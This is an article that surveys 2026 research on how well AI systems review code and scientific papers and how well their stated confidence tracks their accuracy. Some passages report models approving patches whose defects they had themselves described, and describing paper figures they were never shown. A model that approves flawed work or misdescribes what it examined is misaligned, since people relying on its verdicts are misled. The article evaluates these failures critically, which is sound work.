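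The most carefully checked defects are the security flaws in SecPRBench, a benchmark from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It has 265 changes to nine widely used programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of them, the researchers ran an input that triggers the flaw on three versions of the program and required that only the version with the flawed change fail. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. These four scores are too close to rank. The weakest of the eight models, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. Every model missed the same 23 flaws.

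### The right file and the wrong diagnosis

When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually looked at the file that contains it. In CRBugBench, six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. In 68% of the misses in SecPRBench, the reviewer commented on the file that held the flaw but pointed to something else.

In one example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing at memory that the program would already have released. All eight models commented on the right file, but four said the memory would never be released, which is nearly the opposite problem, and the three GPT models reported a logic error.

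A mistaken comment on a flawed file can do more harm than no comment. A programmer who checks the complaint and finds it baseless is likely to conclude that the file is fine, since the reviewer seems to have examined it. Naming the right file is also weak evidence that the reviewer understood the problem. In SecPRBench, when the models reviewed repaired versions of the same code changes, about three in four reviews still named a file where the flaw had been.

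### Do AI reviewers need to agree with human ones?

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports by far the lowest scores. It covers agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which tell a coding agent in ordinary language how to behave in a project. No compiler or test suite can check these files, so review is the only safeguard. The researchers collected and hand-checked 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files, then scored three agents on the 1,912 whose pull requests they could reconstruct. Codex, running GPT-5.5, raised 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 3.9%. Together, the three agents raised 6.9%.

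The agents did not stay quiet about what they missed. Yang, He and Zhou describe three cases that they checked by hand, as illustrations and not as a rate:

- A file in a Microsoft Azure project for the Go language referred to a directory that didn't exist. A human reviewer flagged it. OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's strengths.
- The author of a change to an NVIDIA project had decided to concentrate on Python 3.12 and leave out graphics processors for now. Codex advised keeping support for Python 3.10 and adding the installation source for graphics processors.
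- A human confirmed that an Azure file for Java was right to call Java 21 the current long-term-support version. Codex and Claude Code both said that it was Java 25 and told the author to update the file.

The first case is clearly bad, since the review praised the file for what was wrong with it. The second is weaker because the project chooses which versions to support, so Codex contradicted a decision rather than a fact. The third is weaker still, because Yang, He and Zhou call Java 25 an invented version, but Oracle released it as a long-term-support version in September 2025. If the human commented before that release, the comment was correct at the time, and the agents, running in 2026, judged an old file by newer facts. The error is then as much in the test conditions as in the review.

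CRBugBench has better evidence that AI reviewers endorse flaws. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a condition that didn't do what a code comment and the pull request's description both specified. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 used the defective line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it. The later record shows that the code was wrong in both cases.

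The agents didn't raise 96% to 99% of the human reviewers' concerns, but the study can't show that they missed almost every problem. An agent got no credit for a valid point that wasn't on the human list, as the researchers acknowledge. They also don't report how many of one reviewer's concerns a second human would have raised. Many of the concerns are about whether a rule is worth having or whether a file leaves something out, and two careful maintainers could easily produce lists with little in common.

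Human reviewers' comments are certainly an incomplete list of the problems in code. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, took 200 pull requests whose human reviews contained 391 valid issues. They had six models review the same changes and asked 80 software engineers to check the results, which added 1,114 valid issues. The original reviewers had therefore raised only about a quarter of the final list. The engineers were judging points a model had already made, which probably made some of them easier to accept. Even so, scoring the models against the human comments alone would have counted most of the added issues as mistakes.

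According to *PROBE* (2026), about 85% of the bugs that AI agents reported were valid, though most matched nothing the maintainers had fixed. The agents reported more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while people found more bugs that appear only in a particular environment. In *Active-SWE* (2026), only 9.6% of the valid bugs from GPT-5.5 matched recorded bugs, compared with 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that matches few recorded bugs may therefore be finding other valid ones.

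But this defence has limits. A valid bug may not matter to anyone, and *PROBE* calculates that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade. The reviewers in AACR-Bench also didn't look thorough when scored against a longer answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent, raised 10.1% of the issues on the full list, with a precision of 39.9%. Given only the change and its description, it raised 42.9%, with a precision of 8.7%.

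The concerns that the agents missed in the instruction files also mattered to the people involved. Where the outcome was on record, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent raised. The 71% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the author's response as one sign that a concern was valid. The study gives good evidence that these agents could not replace the human reviewers of these files, but almost no evidence about what share of all the problems the agents caught. The researchers also say that the same agents review source code competently.

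### When the reviewer has to say yes or no

In most of these tests, a reviewer that misses a bug simply doesn't mention it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked the reviewer for a verdict on each patch (proposed fix), so a miss became an explicit approval. They used 90 patches that AI agents had written for problems in Django. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests. According to stricter tests, with some labels corrected by the researchers, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

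Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests. The table gives the results in the order low / medium / high.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
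| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 | $0.044 / $0.095 / $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 | $0.023 / $0.027 / $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 | $0.002 / $0.004 / $0.008 |

The AI reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting. More effort helped, but Opus made nearly all of its gain by medium effort, while Sonnet and Haiku kept improving up to high. The choice of model made little difference at high effort, where the largest model accepted 25 wrong patches and the smallest accepted 28, at about a fifteenth of the cost. Only the Opus comparison followed a plan registered in advance, and 55 patches are too few to show that the models are equally good.

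At low effort, some approvals involved hardly any checking. Opus skipped its reasoning step in 18 of 90 reviews and passed the patch in all 18. The other models also passed every patch they reviewed without reasoning.

The rejections were much more trustworthy. There were 27 false alarms across the nine settings, and in 18 of them the reviewer had found a real defect that the official fix also has. Another 5 were real defects outside what the original report asked for, and one was a real defect within it. Only one described a defect that doesn't occur, and 2 could not be verified. Language models sorted these cases and no person checked the results, but if the sorting is roughly right, the reviewers almost never made up a reason to reject a patch.

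AI reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, they described the defect in their written feedback but approved the patch anyway, so someone who read only the verdict would not have learned about the defect.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, however, because the stricter tests come from the official fix, which can do more than the original report requested. Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, decided that the report didn't require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and clearly required it for only 6. Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted the 32 doubtful patches 65% of the time and the 6 clear ones 31% of the time. The true rate of bad approvals is therefore probably below 45%, but six patches are far too few to estimate by how much.

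Opus made these mistakes even when it was familiar with the code. It could often write out the official fix from memory when given only the text of a report. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it remembered completely, and 27% for problems whose fix it remembered in part. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a patch with the fix it remembers and approve it because the two look alike. The problems whose fix it remembered completely may also be harder to review.

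## Do reviews that look thorough find more of the problems?

How thorough a review looks is only loosely related to how many of the problems it finds. When a large conference gave every paper an AI review, readers rated those reviews as more thorough than the human ones. But about half of the committee members who responded said the AI review had overlooked points a human would likely have caught.

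### The AAAI-26 pilot

In late 2025, the organisers of AAAI-26, a major AI research conference, gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review, alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system ran on GPT-5, took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

The model assessed each paper in five stages: story (the problem, the gap in earlier work and the main contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code in two stages and search the web in another. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and wrote a final version without a score or a recommendation.

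Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each review they received, marking statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated the AI reviews better on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' average was 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors, 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered, and 0.48 for thoroughness. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

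The overall averages behind these differences pool authors and committee members in different proportions. Committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors gave 65% of those about human reviews. If authors mark every review more harshly than committee members do, pooling alone would lower the average for human reviews. But the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors. Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-generated and chose whether to answer.

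The questionnaire also asked committee members about missed points, and 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked something a human would likely have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. Almost as many, 46.6%, agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Authors were less positive on a similar question, with 34.4% saying the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had omitted and 37.6% saying it did not.

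A review can be thorough and still overlook things, so the answers don't contradict each other. Respondents had to know the paper to notice an omission, and many committee members did because they were reviewing it too. The 49.4% is a share of respondents, not of problems, so a review that missed one point could get the same answer as a review that missed ten.

To measure coverage, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS. They used GPT-5.4 to plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, with one error in each copy. The full system found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. Two people also independently judged whether a peer review ought to mention each error in a sample of 35.

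| Kind of error | Planted | Found by single prompt | Found by full system | Worth mentioning, according to both checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

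The system probably missed some errors that were worth mentioning. The last column leaves open the possibility that it missed only errors that weren't, since the checkers agreed on only 63% of the sampled errors. But in the correctness row, nearly all of the sampled errors were worth mentioning, and the system still missed 24%. With seven errors in the sample, this is only a rough indication.

The stage that looked for errors of significance found 82 of the 154, but the final reviews contained only 69, so the system dropped at least 13 when it put the reviews together.

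Even together, the pilot's survey and benchmark can't show that the AI reviews deserved their ratings. Respondents rated reviews of new submissions, while the benchmark used older papers with planted errors, and nobody rated the benchmark reviews for thoroughness. No human took the test, so human reviewers might have scored higher or lower than 63.9%. On the benchmark, the five-stage system found more errors than a single prompt, but no respondent compared the two.

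### Pointing at the right place

One thing that makes a review look thorough is how often it refers to particular parts of the paper. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT's reviews of machine-learning papers averaged 113 references to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations. The human reviews averaged 1.3. (Llama, an openly available model, averaged 0.4, so this is not a feature of AI reviews in general.)

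As with code, pointing to the right place is easier than identifying the problem there. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. A language model then compared the criticisms in pairs. The table shows the share of one human reviewer's points that the other reviewers also covered.

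| | Another human | One AI reviewer | Three AI reviewers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticised the same part of the paper | 43.8% | 64.2% | 83.0% |
| Made the same criticism of it | 25.8% | 27.1% | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer raises about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as a second human does, but it appears to cover far more when reviews are compared only by the passages they discuss. The AI reviewers were limited to five points each, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, so a single AI reviewer could not have matched a typical human review in full. Human reviews also miss problems, so none of these percentages measures the share of all the problems that a reviewer found.

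In the same study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, then compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases. They had good reason to rate it highly, since 60.0% of its points were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's. But those percentages, like the usefulness rate of the code reviewer that missed 92% of the known defects, don't measure what share of the existing problems a review finds.

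A model can even comment on a figure it didn't have. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi gave 165 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 to two older openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models reviewed each paper both with and without its figures. The review form had a field for comments on figures, and Alharbi instructed the models to write "not assessable" there if the figures were unavailable.

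Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. Some of these descriptions may have been accurate, because a paper's text usually explains what its figures show. Alharbi does not separate the descriptions based on the text from those the model invented. Either way, a reader would naturally assume the model had looked at the figures.

### Scores and confidence ratings

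Many AI reviews also include an overall score, which readers might take as a measure of how much is wrong with the paper. In Alharbi's study, the AI scores were nearly useless for this. Human reviewers gave clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10, borderline papers 5.4 and clear accepts 6.8. The two models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of them. When told to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and the statements about figures against the images, they found 22.2%. With the ordinary request, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as accuracy described as falling where the tables show it rising.

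Giving the models a paper's figures as well as its text made their reviews more favourable and less accurate, even though a review based on the whole paper would seem more trustworthy. Scores rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points, while under the ordinary prompt error detection fell from 11% to 6% for Qwen and from 18% to 14% for Pixtral.

Not all models inflate their scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) examined three newer models on 300 submissions to the same conference. It found that the OpenAI and Claude models rated rejected papers and papers accepted as posters much as human reviewers did, but gave comparatively low ratings to the papers chosen for talks.

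In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) ran nine openly available models on a collection of about 28,000 papers, mostly from machine-learning conferences, and asked for a confidence rating with each score. The average scoring error, measured as the distance from the median human score, was between 2.1 and 3.4 points out of 10, depending on the model. Human reviewers of the same paper typically differ by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

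The models' confidence ratings were almost useless for spotting these errors. When the models had the full paper, they nearly always rated their confidence between 7 and 10 out of 10, whether their score matched the human one or was several points too high.

Five of the models had also rated the idea behind each paper from its abstract alone. Their confidence ratings for the ideas varied more, from about 5 to 10. Having the full text raised their confidence, but the average scoring error fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 points for four of the models and rose by 0.5 for the fifth, Llama 3.3. The full text therefore mainly made the models more certain, though the tasks differ slightly because the human scores were for whole papers and not for ideas.

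All nine models were least accurate at scoring weak papers. Their scores were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans rated 3 or lower, but by only about 0.5 to 1 point on papers rated 7 or higher. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, and a reviewer that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would show the same pattern. The smaller errors on good papers therefore don't show that the models understood those papers better.

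Better instructions corrected some of this. Akella and colleagues told two of the models that most papers deserve between 4 and 7 and only 5% deserve an 8 or more, and set them to reason for longer. The average error fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points for one and from 2.8 to 1.8 for the other. Most of the gain may come from lowering every score, since the researchers found that the models agreed no better with human judgement about which papers were good.

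The study shows that readers could not use these confidence ratings to decide which scores to trust. But scoring error does not measure missed problems, because a model could list every flaw in a paper and still give it an 8, or miss them all and give it a fair score by luck.

### Does repeating a wrong number mean noticing it?

In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested whether stronger models lower their scores when a paper contains errors. They had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 review five versions of each of 60 papers posted since September 2026. The first version was the original. In the second, Nguyen and Bagci changed one result reported in the text so that it contradicted the rest of the paper, and in the third they changed five. They deleted the same five numbers from the fourth version and removed the experiments section and every table from the fifth.

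The models estimated where each paper would rank among all submissions, from 0 to 100. The table shows the average fall from the original's score, and how far apart the scores from two reviews of the same original were.

| Reviewer | One wrong number | Five wrong numbers | Five deleted numbers | No experiments or tables | Gap between two reviews of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
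| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

Five wrong numbers lowered a paper's score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, that was less than the difference between two reviews of an unchanged paper. A small penalty may be reasonable, because the correct values could be found or worked out elsewhere in the paper and a reviewer might take the wrong ones for slips. But no similar reason can explain the scores for the version without experiments. Haiku gave those papers practically the same score as the originals, and even Opus took off only about 6 points.

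Most of the reviews nevertheless included wrong numbers from the papers. When a paper had five wrong numbers, at least one appeared in 93% of Haiku's reviews, 92% of Sonnet's and 98% of Opus's. Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers find the errors but their scores hardly reflect them.

The measurement doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. The count included any review with a wrong value in its summary, list of weaknesses or questions. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 81.8% and the altered paper gives it as 84.8% in one place. A review that points out the contradiction would count, but so would one whose summary praises the method for reaching 84.8%.

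As a control, Nguyen and Bagci checked reviews of the original papers and found the same wrong values in only 6% to 14% of them. This rules out coincidence but not copying. To rule out copying, we would need to know how often those reviews contained the five correct values, which the study doesn't report. If they did so about nine times in ten, the reviewers of the altered papers might have been repeating prominent results.

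There is some reason to think the models sometimes noticed the errors. When a paper had one wrong number, that number appeared in 57% of Haiku's reviews, 62% of Sonnet's and 72% of Opus's. A paper usually contains dozens of numbers, and a model that was only copying numbers would probably not include the altered one so often. Still, these percentages are closer to an upper limit on the share of reviews that flagged the error than to an estimate of that share.

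The models could detect such changes when they had the original for comparison, which an ordinary reviewer does not have. In a pilot, they saw the original and the version with five wrong numbers side by side, and preferred the original in 88% to 94% of pairs.

If the model detected the false result, the comments contain a warning and only the score is misleading. Otherwise, the review repeats the result as true, and the author may think someone has checked it.

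### Do longer reviews find more?

Longer reviews find more problems in some tests. On Litvak's psychology papers, the systems rank in nearly the same order by number of comments as by number of planted errors caught, although GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments and 66 with 704. Some of this is expected, since each additional comment is another chance to hit an error.

The number of comments can also reflect the paper's quality. Nguyen and colleagues, who planted errors in papers from eight fields, separately ran their OpenAIReview program on 74 real conference papers. They classed each paper as stronger or weaker by its citations, awards and human review scores, then counted how often the weaker paper in a pair drew more comments. Guessing would identify the weaker paper 50% of the time. The last column of the table below comes from their planted-error test, which used different papers.

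| Model | Comments on stronger papers | Comments on weaker papers | Pairs ranked correctly | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 22.2 | 83% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.1 | 14.6 | 74% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 14.0 | 60% | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 2.2 | 6.8 | 80% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12.7 | 14.4 | 62% | 45.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13.1 | 14.1 | 61% | 33.0% |

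An unusually long list of comments from a given model is a sign of a weaker paper, and a fairly reliable sign when the model is GPT-5.5. The number of comments is much less useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote about the same number of comments on the real papers, but Claude found twice as many of the planted errors. Grok wrote by far the fewest comments and still found more errors than Gemini. The models may have written more or fewer comments on the papers with planted errors, so the columns can't be used to work out how useful each comment was.

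A change of instructions can make reviews both shorter and better. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced their one-sentence prompt with the long one, GPT-5.5 made 69 definite criticisms of the clean machine-learning papers, down from 131, but found 81.1% of the errors planted in altered copies of those papers, up from 63.9%. An author who chose the set of reviews with more criticisms would have chosen the one that missed more errors. Across the systems tested, the long prompt also roughly halved the number of general criticisms.

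## Does a model's stated confidence show how accurate its long output is?

A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to the accuracy of its long output. Across many questions, models tend to be right more often when they state higher confidence. But the stated figure is usually too high on difficult work, and within one long text it may barely distinguish right claims from wrong ones. Most of the research covers confidence in answers, lists or code patches, so applying the findings to reviews takes some inference.

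### Where a confidence figure comes from

It is fairly simple to ask a model for a confidence figure, read its word probabilities or compare repeated runs when the answer is "Paris", but harder when the answer is a review that makes ten comments.

If a user asks a model for one confidence figure for a whole review, it might give 85%. That could mean that 85% of the comments are right, that the main comment is probably right, or that the review is sound overall. Asking about each comment separately helps only if each one makes a single claim, unlike "The control group is too small and the authors used the wrong test," which makes two.

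A model's confidence score for a long output depends on how its word probabilities are combined. Adding up their logarithms makes a long comment look less certain than a short one, since each extra word can only lower the total. Averaging avoids this, but many predictable words can then hide one doubtful number. Michael and colleagues point out another problem with models that reason before they answer. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is very likely to come next, however hard the question is. Many users also can't get these probabilities. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because closed models don't provide the full probabilities.

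Checking for agreement between runs is expensive because eight runs cost eight times as much as one. It also requires finished answers that someone can compare. Two short answers either match or don't, but with two reviews, someone has to decide which comments make the same point. A comment that appears in only one of eight reviews may be a mistake, or it may be a valid point that the other runs missed.

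### Confidence changes less than accuracy

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found them overconfident by 9 percentage points on average. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions.

These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a set whose difficulty they could vary directly. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables.

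With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest versions, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time. The five models trained to reason before answering were right 54.2% of the time, and the six ordinary chat models were right 52.8% of the time. But the reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average, while the chat models stated 66.5%. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, stated about 80% on average and hardly adjusted it for difficulty. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they judge it.

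Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern, which also appears in people, to noise. A question's difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only through the model's imperfect estimate of that difficulty, so confidence changes less than accuracy does. The average overconfidence of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models, and a harder mix would have produced a larger figure. Finding the flaws in a research paper is hard for current models, so they are probably more overconfident there than on trivia.

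Newer models are not always better at judging their own accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models' stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Two models beat the human tester, and larger models generally did better, but some newer models did worse than older ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer, while Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. Across the models in that test, answers given with 90% to 100% confidence were right far less often than the stated confidence implied.

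### Calibration gets worse along a long answer

To measure confidence claim by claim, researchers need to know which claims are right, and in ordinary prose that is often a matter of judgement. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* with SALT, a benchmark of tasks that each have a single correct long answer, which a program can compute in advance. In its six main tasks, models multiply matrices in two ways, predict the output of a program, work out which logical statements are true, replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, and list all the words of a given kind in a passage.

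SALT divides each answer into "atoms", the smallest parts that mean something by themselves. In a matrix, each number is an atom and each row is a "line". If the correct number is 135, both 13 and −135 count as wrong. The six tasks contain about 55,000 atoms. Amit and colleagues ran more than 50 models on these tasks, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro but none of the strongest models of late 2026.

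They then tracked the expected calibration error (ECE) from the beginning of an answer to its end, using the average probability of each atom's words as the model's confidence. The ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end, where confidence and accuracy typically differed by more than 50 percentage points.

Accuracy fell as the answer went on, partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When 15% of the earlier atoms were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, the researchers edited the models' own DNA answers, replacing right letters with wrong ones or the reverse, and had the models continue. Adding mistakes made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting them made it more likely, though by less. Length was also associated with lower accuracy, but nearly all of that decline came within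 about the first 67 atoms.

The figure of 0.5 may exaggerate how poorly calibrated the models were, because SALT compares atoms strictly by position. Suppose the correct list is "monday friday sunday" and the model writes "friday sunday". Both words belong in the list, but each is one place too early, so both count as wrong. One early omission can therefore make a long stretch of correct output count as errors, and the model was probably confident in all of it. When the researchers allowed for such shifts, accuracy rose, especially on the logic task, but they didn't report how much of the rise in ECE would remain.

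Recalibration corrects much of this. In the method that worked best, the researchers took answers they had already graded and grouped the atoms by confidence. They then replaced each new atom's confidence with the share of atoms in its group that were right. If atoms with a raw score near 0.9 had been right 40% of the time, a new atom with that score would get 0.4. The ECE of the recalibrated scores was high at the start of the answer, but it fell quickly and stayed low for most of the answer.

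But recalibration made the confidence figures worse at separating right atoms from wrong ones, because all the atoms in a group get the same number. The method also needs marked answers from the same model, task and prompt. To recalibrate a reviewer's confidence in its comments, someone would first have to check many of its comments on similar papers.

### A figure can rank well and still be too high

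Suppose a model judges 100 code patches, of which 35 are correct. If it gives every patch a 35% chance of being correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose between patches. If it gives every correct patch 95% and every wrong one 90%, its average confidence is about 92%, far above the 35% that are correct, but sorting the patches by confidence still puts all the correct ones at the top.

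Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the example, the first model scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

Real models can resemble either one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote patches for 100 hard programming tasks, and the same models then estimated the chance that each patch worked. In a study of long research tasks by Li and colleagues, five open-weight models searched the web for dozens of steps and stated their confidence at each step. The table gives the results of both studies.

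| Models and task | Average confidence | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, judging patches | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, judging patches | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, judging patches | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Five models, halfway through a research task | 77% | 31% | 0.60 |
| The same five models, at the end | 65% | 31% | 0.85 |

Halfway through the research tasks, the models were far too confident and their confidence said little about which runs would succeed. At the end, they were still overconfident by 34 points, but the ranking was good. (The ECE was also 0.34, which means the models were overconfident, or at best accurate, in every confidence group.)

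Li and colleagues think early confidence figures are a poor guide to the final answer because the models keep changing direction, so an early figure may describe a search that is later abandoned. In one run, a model looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador was 70% confident at the start of a search it soon dropped. On one of the three question sets, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, confidence at the last step was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones.

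The final confidence figures were useful despite being too high. When the researchers treated any figure below 90% as a warning, they caught 76% of the failed runs, and 88% of the warnings were correct. Applied halfway through a run, the same rule caught 96% of the failures, but only because it flagged nearly every run. Restarting a task when the final confidence was low also gave better results than interrupting it midway.

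A user can set such a threshold only after comparing the model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy. Someone who assumed that 90% confidence meant 90% accuracy would not treat an answer with 85% confidence as likely to be wrong.

Judging a patch is closer to reviewing, and on that task confidence scores ranked patches barely better than chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, recalibrating the scores with a fitted curve reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, which is nearly perfect calibration. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because a rising curve changes the scores without changing their order.

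Asking the models to look for bugs before they gave a probability also made them less overconfident. One model gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working. When told to look for problems, it found that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and lowered its estimate to 25%. The patch failed. Across the models, the share of failing patches rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in working and failing patches by about the same amount. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more for failing patches, which suggests they were detecting real bugs, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

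The studies also disagree about which measure of confidence works best. In Li's research tasks, asking the model how confident it was worked better than word probabilities, and usually better than agreement across eight runs. In SALT, word probabilities worked better than asking, for both ranking and calibration. This is probably because Li's models could weigh a whole search before judging one answer, while SALT's had to judge dozens of numbers or letters. SALT's result is also a poor guide to reviews, because its answers contain almost no prose, and word probabilities in a review would also reflect how fluent the text is.

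Even in SALT, confidence ranked atoms weakly within a single answer, where Amit and colleagues found an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Scores can be higher when researchers pool many answers, because a model may be more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones even if its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong within either. Readers most need the ranking within a single answer, since an author with one review needs to know which of its comments are more likely to be right.

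### A case where confidence pointed the wrong way

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on matching three short handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The models stated their confidence in each match. For five of the six, higher confidence did not mean a better chance of being right.

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no relationship between stated confidence and correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong, with correlations from −0.14 to −0.27. Only Claude Fable 5 had a positive correlation, a weak 0.12.

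When the models saw the answers without any background, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 64% confidence on average and was right 63% of the time. That is almost perfect by the usual measure of overconfidence, but its stated confidence didn't help distinguish its right matches from its wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 stated only 67% confidence and was right 94% of the time. DeepSeek V4 stated 88% and was right 23% of the time, and its stated confidence varied so little that it could hardly have carried information about individual answers.

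Lee's study provides much weaker evidence than the others. Its 1,081 sessions all used the same three texts, so the correlations depend heavily on which of the three happened to be easy for a model. The set also contains a misleading clue, since the youngest writer's answer is the most formal, and this will naturally produce confident mistakes. The results show that stated confidence can fail completely as a guide to accuracy on a task, but not how often that happens.

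GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence also varied with the task. It averaged about 62% in Lee's study but was above 90% for almost everything in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. A user who has learned how often the model is right when it states 90% confidence on one kind of task can't assume the same accuracy on another.

### Does longer reasoning help?

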